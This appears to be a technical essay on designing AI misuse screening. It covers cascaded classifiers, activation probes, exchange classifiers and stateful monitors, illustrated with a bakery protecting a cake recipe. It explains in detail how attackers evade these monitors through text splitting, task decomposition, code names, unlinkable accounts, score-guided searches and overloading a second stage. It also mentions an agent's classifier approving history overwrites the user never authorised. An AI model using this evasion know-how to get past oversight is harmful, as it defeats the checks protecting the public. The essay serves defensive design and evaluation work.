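Suppose customers make 100 attempts to get the recipe. The first check escalates 95 of them to the guard, which catches 90% of those. The cascade therefore catches about 86 attempts, compared with 90 if the guard checked everything and 81 under the exemption. The figure of 81 holds only if customers don't know about the exemption. A customer who knows about it can qualify for it every time by writing short messages. To get past the cascade, she has to make the message itself look harmless, which is harder than keeping it short.

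The first check can raise many false alarms because a flagged message only gets a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, and accepted that it would also flag a tenth of ordinary traffic. If it were the only check and refused everything it flagged, customers would soon leave.

### Reading the reply together with the prompt

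Text splitting had defeated Anthropic's separate classifiers for prompts and replies, so the researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and reply together. This change increased the compute needed for screening, which later fell. The exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone, as an ordinary input check does. As the main model writes its reply, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens along with everything before it. It caches its work on the prompt so that it doesn't have to repeat it for every batch.

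This helps against text splitting because some of the evidence is in the input and some is in the answer. When a customer scatters a request through a long message, an input check has only the fragments and an odd instruction to work with, so it would have to put the request together before the main model has done so. The main model often rejoins the fragments as it starts to answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block.

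A separate reply check might catch this too, unless the reply uses code names that only the prompt explains.

The researchers used their input classifier unchanged as the exchange classifier, so they didn't have to train anything new. The cost rose by 50% because the replies now went through a larger model.

The exchange classifier helps much less against task decomposition. If a customer asks how hot the oven should be and the model answers 180 degrees, the exchange looks as harmless as the question or the answer alone.

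An earlier experiment, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), suggests how much screening replies helps. The researchers sampled prompts from a programme that paid people to attack Anthropic's first version of this screening. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against the main model's refusals alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. Exempting replies from screening would therefore have quadrupled the success rate on these prompts, from 0.5% to 2%. The classifiers in that test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any service. An improved version, with a false-positive rate of 1.74%, did even better on the same prompts, but the attackers hadn't designed them to beat it.

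### How a probe reuses the main model's work

As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight it has learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

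Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation a probe adds to a main model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The main model has 27 billion parameters and uses about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe increases its computation by less than a thousandth of one percent.

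A good probe is harder to train than to run, because the training labels mark a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. Two replies might both begin by telling the customer to preheat the oven, but only one might go on to reveal the recipe for the house cake. Training the probe to flag every token of that reply would teach it to associate preheating an oven with harm. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag.

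In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the resulting probe. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In Anthropic's final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the classifier. The decision on those is based on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

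Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade inside the probe itself. It starts with the linear calculation and stops if the probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it adds terms that multiply two activations together, then three, and so on. This performed about as well as always calculating every term, and on average used slightly more parameters than a linear probe. Because a linear probe already takes so little compute, the cascade's main benefit is the extra accuracy on unclear cases.

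### Anthropic's four systems compared

The table shows the results for each stage of Anthropic's redesign. Compute is relative to the oldest system. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries | Refusal rate on real traffic | Escalation rate |
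|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | No second stage |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | No second stage |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | About 10% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | About 5.5% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the saving in the third row, roughly a factor of two. The rest comes from a newer classifier and more efficient software, which would have cut the cost of the exchange classifier to about a third even if it had still run on everything.

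The probe made a bigger difference. With c₁ close to zero and e at 5.5%, the formula gives a cost of 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Anthropic's measured costs fell by the same factor. When screening costs this little, exempting messages from it would save almost nothing.

The robustness figures are less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. If the first and last systems were equally weak, there would be about a 15% chance that the last system had at most one of the 14 weaknesses found across the two, given how many queries each received. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 queries, and a rate that far below the oldest system's would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The classifiers also protected different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments before testing the two-stage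 cascade. The results are good evidence that the cheaper systems are no weaker than the original, but they don't establish which of the three newer ones is strongest.

None of the paid testers found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from either cascade. But experts outside that programme did find such methods against the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

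### Where the 23.7% and 1% figures come from

Anthropic's two best-known figures for the cost of screening, 23.7% and about 1%, aren't directly comparable. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% figure for two classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which screened for chemical-weapons content and protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They applied estimated costs per token to a random sample of queries from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives about 1% as the cost of the final cascade "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic".

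The percentage a guard adds depends on the cost of the main model. A guard that costs 20 cents adds 20% to a reply that costs a dollar, but only 4% to one that costs five dollars. Opus was Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models, so some of the fall from 23.7% to 1% probably comes from the change of model. The relative compute figures in the table avoid this problem because they compare the classifiers with one another. Multiplying 23.7% by the final system's 3.5% gives 0.8%, but its closeness to 1% is partly luck, because the system that scores 100 in the table used a different pair of classifiers, which also screened for biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

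The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 classifiers, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Google DeepMind. The probes check prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks, but don't check its replies. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

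Their cascade has two thresholds. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends anything in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The researchers also report that a cascade of this kind beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Escalating 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the fiftieth probably reflects a lower escalation rate or shorter than average escalated prompts. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

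The results depend heavily on the kind of attack. This table gives the share that each check missed.

| Attack | Simple linear probe | Probe chosen for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful prompt | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful request inside a very long text | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that gradually becomes harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
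| Harmful request that a model has rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long text because it averages its score over the whole prompt. If 50 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, they contribute less than 0.01% of the average. Using the single highest-scoring token instead avoids this dilution, but a long text has more chances to produce one high score by accident. Two probes of this type flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts. The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest of those averages, and it flagged 1.2%. Training a probe on long text also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

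A probe that works on long inputs removes one common reason for an exemption. The main model has to process the whole document anyway, so a service with such a probe gains little by leaving the end unscreened.

The last row of the table is less encouraging, because the chosen probe missed more than two-fifths of the rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The gradual conversations are the table's closest match to a splitting attack, and the probe missed about twice as many of those as Flash did. Even those conversations eventually became openly malicious, whereas an attacker who decomposes a task never has to send an openly malicious request.

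### A second stage can also lose detections

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second check that can overrule the first cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%, in Anthropic's test of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

The increase follows from the formula for misses. In auto mode, the second stage reviews only actions the first stage flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but cannot catch one the first stage missed. Both stages get almost the same prompt, but the first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers with a single token, while the second reasons through the case before answering.

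In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier could treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned.

There are only 52 real cases, so a 17% miss rate means about nine misses, and a single case changes the rate by two percentage points. The larger synthetic sample supports the same conclusion, though misses rose less there.

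The second stage is probably still worth having. Auto mode stops the agent and asks a person for help after 20 denials in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 5,000 checked calls with both stages, but after only about 235 with the first stage alone. Many users would turn off a system that interrupted them that often, and then no check would run.

A designer can limit the loss by giving the second stage less power to overrule the first. For example, Google's upper threshold flags the highest-scoring prompts without running a second model, and Anthropic's cascade that screens for chemical and biological weapons content includes the probe's score in the final decision.

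### Topic gates and routes for clean inputs

Some two-stage systems are closer to exempting content by topic. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2025 safeguards as using a lightweight topic filter that triggers a more expensive classifier only in areas of high potential harm. For biological risks, the filter checks whether the content is related to biology. Off-topic content is exempt from the expensive classifier, even though the filter doesn't test whether it is harmful.

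If a customer gives every chemical the name of a cake ingredient, a topic filter may classify the conversation as baking. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack, so strange instructions about code names might raise the score it assigns even when the subject looks innocent.

A topic gate may work better than a harm score against task decomposition. A gate for biology escalates even an innocent biology question, which a harm check would probably score low. This helps only if the second stage can consider several questions together, since a stateless one would pass each question individually.

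How much a topic gate saves depends on its escalation rate, which is the share of messages on the topic. That share may be small for biology on a general chatbot, but a bakery's chatbot that escalated every question about cake would escalate most of its traffic and save almost nothing.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router that sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist guards, such as one for cybersecurity. If the router detects no sign of a violation, the conversation takes the "null route" and no specialist guard checks it. The router is itself a guard model trained to recognise harm, so the null route is more like a low score in a cascade than like OpenAI's topic gate.

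The bypass saves little compute in the larger versions of this design. The five specialists have 0.6 billion parameters each, or 3 billion in total, while the largest router has 8 billion. If compute is proportional to size, running every specialist on every conversation would add less than 40% to the compute that router uses. The researchers aimed to identify the type of harm more accurately. Their F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 91% on familiar sources to 66% on unfamiliar ones. The main results don't separate harmful conversations that took the null route from those that a specialist missed, so a team that adopted the design to save money would need to measure the null route's misses itself.

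### Whether a low score is itself an exemption

The cascade also exempts messages from the second check if their first score is low, just as the bakery's rule exempts short messages. This matters little if the first check detects nearly all attacks, but it may miss a new kind.

In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested this in November 2026 on requests to websites, where security teams use cascades in much the same way. They removed one family of attacks at a time from the data used to train the first stage and set its thresholds. Then they measured how many attacks from that family the first stage escalated at a threshold that escalated about 5% of harmless requests.

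One family of attacks was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folders that a website makes public. A small classifier called ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of these attacks after training on similar ones, but only about 55% without that training. A simpler classifier based on short strings of characters escalated 97% with the training and 2% without it. Across ten training runs of ModernBERT without similar attacks, the share escalated varied from 50% to 81%. ModernBERT also gave between 37% and 60% of the attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks, so nobody could have spotted those attacks from their scores.

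Two hosted models, Jev and Clef, did much better. They answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, and the researchers didn't train them on website attacks. Both escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. The attack collections are public, so the models' original training data, which their makers don't disclose, may have included them. Jev also escalated all nine test attacks that became public after its release, though nine is a small sample. Some of its success came from the general shape of such requests, since it also escalated 37% of requests in which the researchers had replaced the attack with a harmless value.

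A low escalation rate makes a cascade cheaper, but it makes the problem worse because new attacks may not reach the second stage. When the first stage could escalate only 0.1% of harmless requests, Jev caught between 82% and 97% of the attacks in each family and Clef caught between 68% and 91%. ModernBERT caught 6% of path traversal attacks.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* found the same weakness with jailbreak prompts, which are closer to the bakery's problem. Its second stage, a classifier based on word frequencies, confidently classified 72.2% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as harmless, so they never reached the third stage. Running the third stage on everything would have caught 97.5% of these attacks. But the reported accuracy implies that the third stage also flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test, so part of its success came from flagging too much.

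The objection is therefore right about first checks that have learned only a narrow set of attacks, because they can be nearly as bad as an exemption against a new kind of attack. An operator can reduce this weakness by choosing a better first check or escalating more inputs. The cascade also still catches familiar attacks, which a rule exempting short messages lets through.

Neither study tested split requests. Most pieces of a decomposed task will get a low score from the cascade's first stage, so a stateful second stage needs to receive the low-scoring messages too. Otherwise it will miss the attack, just as it would if those messages were exempt from screening.

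Attackers can also target the first score directly. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran an automated search that edited attacks, using Jev's probability as a guide, and got 43% of them past Jev within 300 queries. Jev's answers vary, and when the researchers resubmitted the successful requests, it escalated them 60% of the time. Clef gives the same answer every time, so the 26% of attacks that got past it within 150 queries kept working. The bakery shouldn't reveal its scores to customers, who could use them to guide a similar search.

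Attackers can also try to overload the second stage. Adding about 3,000 characters of filler to harmless requests made Clef escalate 97% of them, compared with about 4% normally. If the second stage can handle ten requests a second, about ten padded requests a second would fill it. If the service lets messages through when the second stage is busy, an attacker could then skip the second check at will. The service needs a limit on how many escalations one account can cause, and it should hold or refuse suspicious messages until the second stage can check them.

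### Services that can't use probes

A probe needs the main model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use one. The bakery buys access through an API that returns only text, so it has to rely on its provider's probes or use a separate classifier as its first check. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own GPUs can train a probe, but it needs to train another for each new model because the activations differ.

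A separate first check can still be cheap. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* estimates that a word-frequency classifier on an ordinary processor costs $0.17 per million requests. Kisielewicz and colleagues paid about $26 per million requests for Jev, with five questions about each. Jev typically took 300 milliseconds, about two-thirds of it for the network round trip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa expect their chip to return a guard's verdict in a millisecond or less, but nobody has manufactured it yet.

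At AWS's prices, the bakery's content filter costs $240 per million messages, or $180 with the short-message exemption. If the bakery put Jev in front of the filter and escalated 10% of messages, it would pay about $26 + 0.1 × $240 = $50 per million. Using the word-frequency classifier instead of Jev would bring that down to about $24. Both options are far cheaper than the exemption, as long as the escalated messages aren't much longer than average. The extra $26 for Jev is probably worth paying, because the word-frequency classifier is the same type as the one that passed 72.2% of unfamiliar jailbreaks with high confidence. But Jev's results on new attacks come from website traffic, so the bakery would need to test it on chat messages first.

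## Keeping exempted messages in view of later checks

To save money, some service operators will still want to skip even a cheap check for short messages or routine tool calls. They can limit the damage by exempting an input only if a later check will read it in time to stop the harm.

Claude Code's auto mode follows this rule when it lets edits inside a project folder skip the classifier. Each edit is a tool call, and the classifier reads the session's earlier tool calls when it reviews a new one. If the agent writes a script and then tries to run it, Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script would do, even if the script builds a dangerous command out of harmless-looking parts. Most edits do nothing until somebody runs the file, so the later check usually happens before an edit can do harm.

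Later checks can miss material that isn't in the record. The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so it can't read a script that the agent downloaded rather than wrote. Anthropic handles that case with a separate rule against running code copied from outside sources. There is also no later check if the user runs the script from an ordinary terminal the next day.

The bakery could apply the same rule by letting short messages skip the input check but recording them for a stateful monitor to read. It would then have to decide what to store, how far the record should reach, when to run the monitor and what to do when it flags someone.

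### What to store

The simplest record is the full text of the conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* describes a monitor that judges each new step together with the steps before it, and that stopped 93% of split-up tasks. It is a small model with a carefully written prompt, and it outperformed Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The paper also reports 90% lower costs and 50% shorter delays, presumably compared with a reasoning model such as o3-mini. A monitor that rereads earlier steps will usually still cost more than a guard that checks each message alone, because it has more to read.

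An attacker may hide the pieces among unrelated tasks. The researchers report that their monitors remained robust when they mixed in many random tasks and used automated methods to search for weaknesses. Pramod and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that harmless tasks make an attack harder to recognise. These claims can both be true if harmless tasks weaken a well-prompted monitor less than they weaken others, so a team that writes its own prompt should test it on mixed conversations.

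A regular customer's full message history may be too long for a monitor to read. Brown and colleagues compared keeping a user's latest messages with keeping the most suspicious ones. Harmless messages soon push an attack out of a record of the latest messages, but not out of a record of the most suspicious ones. Keeping the most suspicious messages instead of the latest raised Llama-3-70B's detection score by 0.15, but it raised the score of a small guard model trained on this kind of attack only from 0.76 to 0.79.

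Keeping the most suspicious messages also helped when harmful ones were rare. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, most flags were wrong, but the share of correct flags stayed between 13% and 19% whether one prompt in 10 was harmful or one in 4,000. When the guard judged prompts one at a time, that share fell from 16% to almost nothing as harmful prompts became rarer.

To keep exempt messages in this kind of record, the bakery would have to reserve space for messages without a score. Short messages need little space. A thousand messages of 10 tokens each take up 10,000 tokens, well within the 32,000 that Brown and colleagues assume a monitor can hold, though the replies take up more. If the exemption covered long documents, keeping them in the record would be much harder.

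Isak and Dressman propose storing a tally instead of text. Their system, Magnet, uses expert-written lists of the parts each kind of attack needs. A language model reads the assistant's replies in each session and marks which parts they supplied. Suppose the bakery lists flour, fat, oven temperature, mixing order and filling. A session about flour is recorded as 10000 and one about oven temperature as 00100. Magnet combines them into 10100, so the customer has two of the five parts. It flags her when she has collected a set fraction of the parts. Harmless sessions and repeated questions don't change the tally.

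On 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, compared with 72% for a monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages. When attackers flooded the record with 25 copies of one session, Magnet caught 66% and the other monitor 43%, but with 5 to 15 copies neither was consistently better. The other monitor could also defeat exact copies by removing duplicates before choosing its 20 messages. Magnet's main weakness is that it can detect only attacks whose parts an expert has already listed.

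Magnet suits a short-message exemption because it reads only replies. The bakery could exempt "and the oven?" from the input check without affecting the tally, as long as Magnet still reads the answer.

### How far the record should reach

A record of each conversation is the easiest to keep because the service already has the text, but it fails when the customer opens a new conversation for each question. A record for each account covers that case. Magnet and the monitor that Brown and colleagues tested both work at the account level.

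Covering several accounts is harder, because the service can't compare every message with every other it has received. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) sort incoming requests into clusters of similar content. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. If a cluster collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay, because the language model rarely runs.

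In a simulation with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 66% and the other caught 55%, at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a large service would have far more of it than the simulation did.

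Six people who could inspect the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could spread one attack over several clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to check several nearby clusters at once. People developing a jailbreak tend to try variants of it from different accounts, and the monitor unexpectedly caught many of these attempts too.

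This design also depends on suspicion scores, so an exempt request can't help a cluster reach the threshold for review. Liao and colleagues instead retrieve earlier queries that serve the same goal, even if they are worded very differently, and classify them together. The retrieved queries could include exempt messages if the service adds those messages to the index it searches.

### When to run the monitor

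Running a monitor after every turn gives the earliest warning, but the cost grows quickly if the monitor rereads the whole conversation. Suppose each exchange has a 10-token message and a 200-token reply. Over 20 exchanges, a monitor that runs after each one reads 44,100 tokens. If it runs after every fifth exchange, it reads 10,500, but the customer can get up to four more answers before the next run. Caching the earlier text would make frequent runs cheaper.

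*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that runs at every token and carries a memory forward from one token to the next. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The probe reduced the service's output by only 0.6%, but it needed an extra GPU.

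How often a slower monitor has to run depends on how quickly an attack reaches its goal. Pramod and colleagues measure the window between an agent's first harmful step and the action that completes the goal. For split-up tasks, the median window was 10 messages. A monitor that runs every 10 messages will run at least once during a window of that length, while one that runs every 20 will miss about half of such windows.

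A monitor can run in time and still fail to flag a harmful task before the window closes. The best monitors in that study scored 0.95 at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, but all of them did poorly at flagging split-up tasks within the window. Some of those failures may have been flags that came too early, which also count as wrong on this measure.

Other designs run the expensive check only when something triggers it. *THRD* (2026), a defence for long conversations, checks replies when the risk looks moderate, when a turn looks high-risk but the conversation has been judged safe, or when the conversation is long. It checks a reply after the user has received it and uses the result to decide how to handle the next turn. So a user whose questions all look low-risk would avoid this check until late in the conversation.

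### An exemption budget

A risk-based trigger doesn't suit unscored messages, but the bakery can still count them. An exemption budget limits how many exempt messages can go unread before the monitor has to run.

Suppose the budget is three. The assistant answers the customer's first three short questions about the cake without an input check. Her fourth short question would exceed the budget, so the monitor reads all four before the assistant answers. If the monitor catches 93% of attempts when it has at least four of the six questions, as assumed earlier, she usually gets three answers instead of six. With a budget of five, she would get five answers before the monitor ran, and with a budget of six, the monitor wouldn't run at all.

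The budget should therefore be smaller than the number of pieces in the shortest attack that matters. The agent tasks that Pramod and colleagues used had three to thirteen steps, so the monitor would run before the last step of every task only if the budget were two or less.

Several details determine whether the budget works:

- **It should belong to the account.** If it starts again with each conversation, the customer can ask three questions and open a new one.
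- **It should count messages or answers.** Six questions of 10 tokens each would use only 60 tokens of a budget measured in input tokens. An exemption for the unread ends of long documents needs a token budget, since one message could contain an entire attack.
- **The record should outlast each run.** Otherwise the customer can send one real question and three messages saying "thanks", wait for the monitor to run, and start again. The monitor would never see two of her questions together.

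The budget also reduces the saving. If every account uses up its budget, the bakery's 4,000 short messages trigger 1,000 runs. Each run reads the 500-token policy, four messages and the three replies so far, for a total of 1,140 tokens. Together the runs use 1.14 million tokens, while the exemption saves 2.04 million, so the bakery still saves a net 0.9 million, or about 13% of the tokens it originally used for screening.

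That calculation leaves out the long messages, which could contain some of the pieces. On average, six long messages arrive for every four short ones. If the monitor also reads the long messages and their replies, each run takes 4,140 tokens, and the runs cost twice what the exemption saves. A larger budget barely helps, because the monitor still has to read the same text eventually. The exemption saves money only if the bakery keeps a much smaller record, such as a tally, or would have run the monitor anyway.

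US rules on cash transactions use the same idea. A bank must report any cash transaction over $10,000, so a customer might try to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. Under 31 CFR 1010.313, the bank must treat these deposits as one transaction if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Each small deposit can go through without its own report, but the bank still has to count it toward the day's total. Deposits spread over several days can stay under the daily limit, which is one reason the regulations separately forbid splitting transactions to avoid a report.

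### What to do when the monitor flags someone

The mildest response is to withdraw the exemption, so that the customer's short messages go through the input check again. An honest customer would hardly notice the change. But the check will pass the customer's questions if they all look innocent, so the bakery also needs a way to stop the next answer. It could hold that answer until a stronger model or a person has reviewed the record. Brown and colleagues' design goes further and refuses all later requests from a flagged user.

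When auto mode's classifier denies an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and requests human input. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

Refusals also give an attacker information. In one test by Sun and colleagues, attacks succeeded about 9% and 0% of the time against two simple defences when attackers had one attempt at each piece. With one retry, about 99% succeeded against both. Withdrawing an exemption or alerting a reviewer reveals less to the attacker than a refusal does, though neither stops an answer by itself. The bakery could use these two responses when the evidence is weak and refuse only when it is strong.

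### Several accounts, several companies

Sun and colleagues' main argument concerns an attacker whose accounts the service can't link. Suppose six new accounts each ask the bakery one question about sponge cake. They might belong to six home bakers or to one person who will combine the answers at home. The service receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't distinguish them by analyzing the messages.

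The service can then stop the attacker only by refusing honest people too. In the simplest case, with one recipe to protect and one attempt at each question, the lowest success rate it can achieve is

max(0, 1 − B / D)

where D is the number of honest requests for the least common piece, for each attack, and B is the number of honest requests the service is willing to refuse. If 20 honest customers ask that question for every attacker who does, stopping every attack means refusing all 20. If the bakery will refuse only five, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. This assumes a defender who knows exactly what each question could contribute to, so real monitors will usually do worse.

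The researchers tested several monitors on programming tasks in which attackers used unlinkable accounts. They included honest requests for the same pieces of code and aimed to block no more than 1% of those requests. The last row of the table shows a defender who always knows which piece of code each request supplies and is set to stop every attack.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded, familiar kinds of task | Honest requests blocked | Attacks that succeeded, new kinds of task | Honest requests blocked |
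|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, modelled on the one that stopped 93% | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of each piece | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

The cumulative monitor's poor results don't contradict the earlier 93%, because in that test the whole attack arrived in one conversation. TwinGate's results are more surprising, since its designers built it for traffic without user identities. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that the system recognised more than 76% of malicious goals with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The later study, which has the same lead author, added honest users who wanted the same pieces as the attackers. It also used different tasks, so the overlap with honest requests may explain only part of the difference.

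Monitors did better when few honest people asked for the same things as attackers. On the new kinds of task, with only one honest request for each attack request, the cumulative monitor reduced the attackers' success rate to about 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% with five attempts. Monitors may therefore protect specialised knowledge better than information that many people ask for.

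Linking accounts can help against an attacker who uses several. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, payment details, reputation and limits on how fast people can send requests. The bakery could also offer the exemption only to accounts with some history, so that an attacker doesn't get a new budget with every new account. These measures make the service less convenient for honest newcomers, and a patient attacker can prepare accounts in advance.

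Even with linked accounts, the bakery's record can't include questions that a customer asks another company. This limits what any monitor can achieve, and Liao and colleagues describe their retrieval method as a tool for triage, not a complete defence. Exempt messages are still worth keeping in the record, since some attackers will stay with one company or one account.

### Privacy and contracts that forbid storage

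A stateful monitor needs a record of what people asked, and that record could leak or be used in a lawsuit. Some business customers' contracts also require the provider to delete prompts and replies as soon as it has answered.

A monitor for a single conversation can often work under such a contract, because chat software usually resends the earlier turns with each new message. The provider can check all the turns and then delete them. The check must include the exempt turns, and the provider can't be sure that the customer's software has sent a complete and unaltered history.

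For longer storage, a tally such as Magnet's reveals less than the messages, but it isn't anonymous. A note that a named person has collected three of the five parts of a weapon may be more damaging than the original questions, especially if it is wrong. The contract may also forbid storing the tally. A service can delete records after a fixed time, but the monitor will then miss any attack spread over a longer period.

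If a contract doesn't let the provider keep any records, the provider can't promise that a later check will cover an exempt message from an earlier conversation. The safer choice is to give those customers no exemption, or to have them run the monitor on their own systems and keep the records themselves. The second option works only if the provider trusts the customer to act on the flags.

### Students and researchers who ask the same questions

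A pastry student might ask all six of the attacker's questions in one afternoon. A monitor that correctly links the questions will still be wrong about why the student asked them. Magnet would give the student and the attacker the same tally because, by design, it ignores what people say about their purpose.

When attackers are rare, even a small false-positive rate can flag many more honest customers than attackers. Suppose 5 of the bakery's 10,000 accounts belong to attackers, and the monitor catches 93% of them but also flags 1.5% of the others. It will flag about 150 honest customers and four or five attackers, so only about 3% of its flags will be right. Closing every flagged account would be absurd, but having a person read about 155 records might be reasonable if the bakery were protecting something dangerous.

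A service can require stronger evidence before it refuses anyone. It can get some of that evidence by reading what an agent does with the answers, because a student and an attacker may ask the same questions and then give the agent different tasks. The service can also verify researchers and set a more lenient threshold for them while keeping their messages in the record, as OpenAI does with vetted users. A student without an institution to vouch for them will have a harder time getting verified, so the service needs to offer a quick way to appeal.

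## Testing an exemption before release and auditing it afterwards

Before exempting any messages, a team can test the proposed rule in a shadow run, in which the service marks the messages that the rule would skip but screens them anyway. Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow run on real traffic in December 2025 to measure how often their final cascade would refuse people. A month-long run would show the bakery how many checks the rule would save, how many false alarms it would avoid, and which attacks the check still catches among short messages. It wouldn't show what customers will do once they can exploit the rule, so the team also has to attack the exemption.

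### A paired test

A paired test runs the same attacks with the exemption on and with it off, and changes nothing else.

1. Write a set of harmless tasks. The bakery could invent several hundred cake recipes, give the assistant one at a time, and forbid it to reveal them. The tester's task is to get the recipe.
2. Prepare each task twice, as a single request and as a split conversation. Include the ordinary messages that would surround the pieces.
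3. Run every task with no screening at all, and set aside those that the main model can't complete.
4. Run the remaining conversations from start to finish with the exemption off and then on. Clear the monitor's records and restore any files between runs.
5. Confirm from the log which checks ran on which messages.
6. Give the results to a grader who doesn't know which setting produced them.

The third step matters because an attack may fail through the agent's own mistakes rather than because a check worked, as most failed attempts on DecompBench's split tasks did. There is also a statistical reason. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that in tests of cheaper model versions, items whose outcome is unlikely to change add cost but no information about the difference between versions.

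Clearing the records stops a stateful monitor from using what it stored during the first run to recognise the second, but it can make the test slow. Kothamasu and colleagues had to reset a full set of databases and file servers before each task, so one agent took about 15 hours on the whole tasks and 36 on the split ones. Running both sets of tasks with an exemption on, and again with it off, would take about four days.

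The log matters because screening can fail open. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, from the documentation for the AI testing tool Promptfoo, warns that Google's Vertex AI platform can continue without Model Armor screening when that service is unavailable. If that happened while the exemption was off, the exempted inputs would go unscreened in both runs and the exemption would look harmless. Promptfoo advises treating skipped and partial results as indeterminate, and recording the version of the screening settings with every result.

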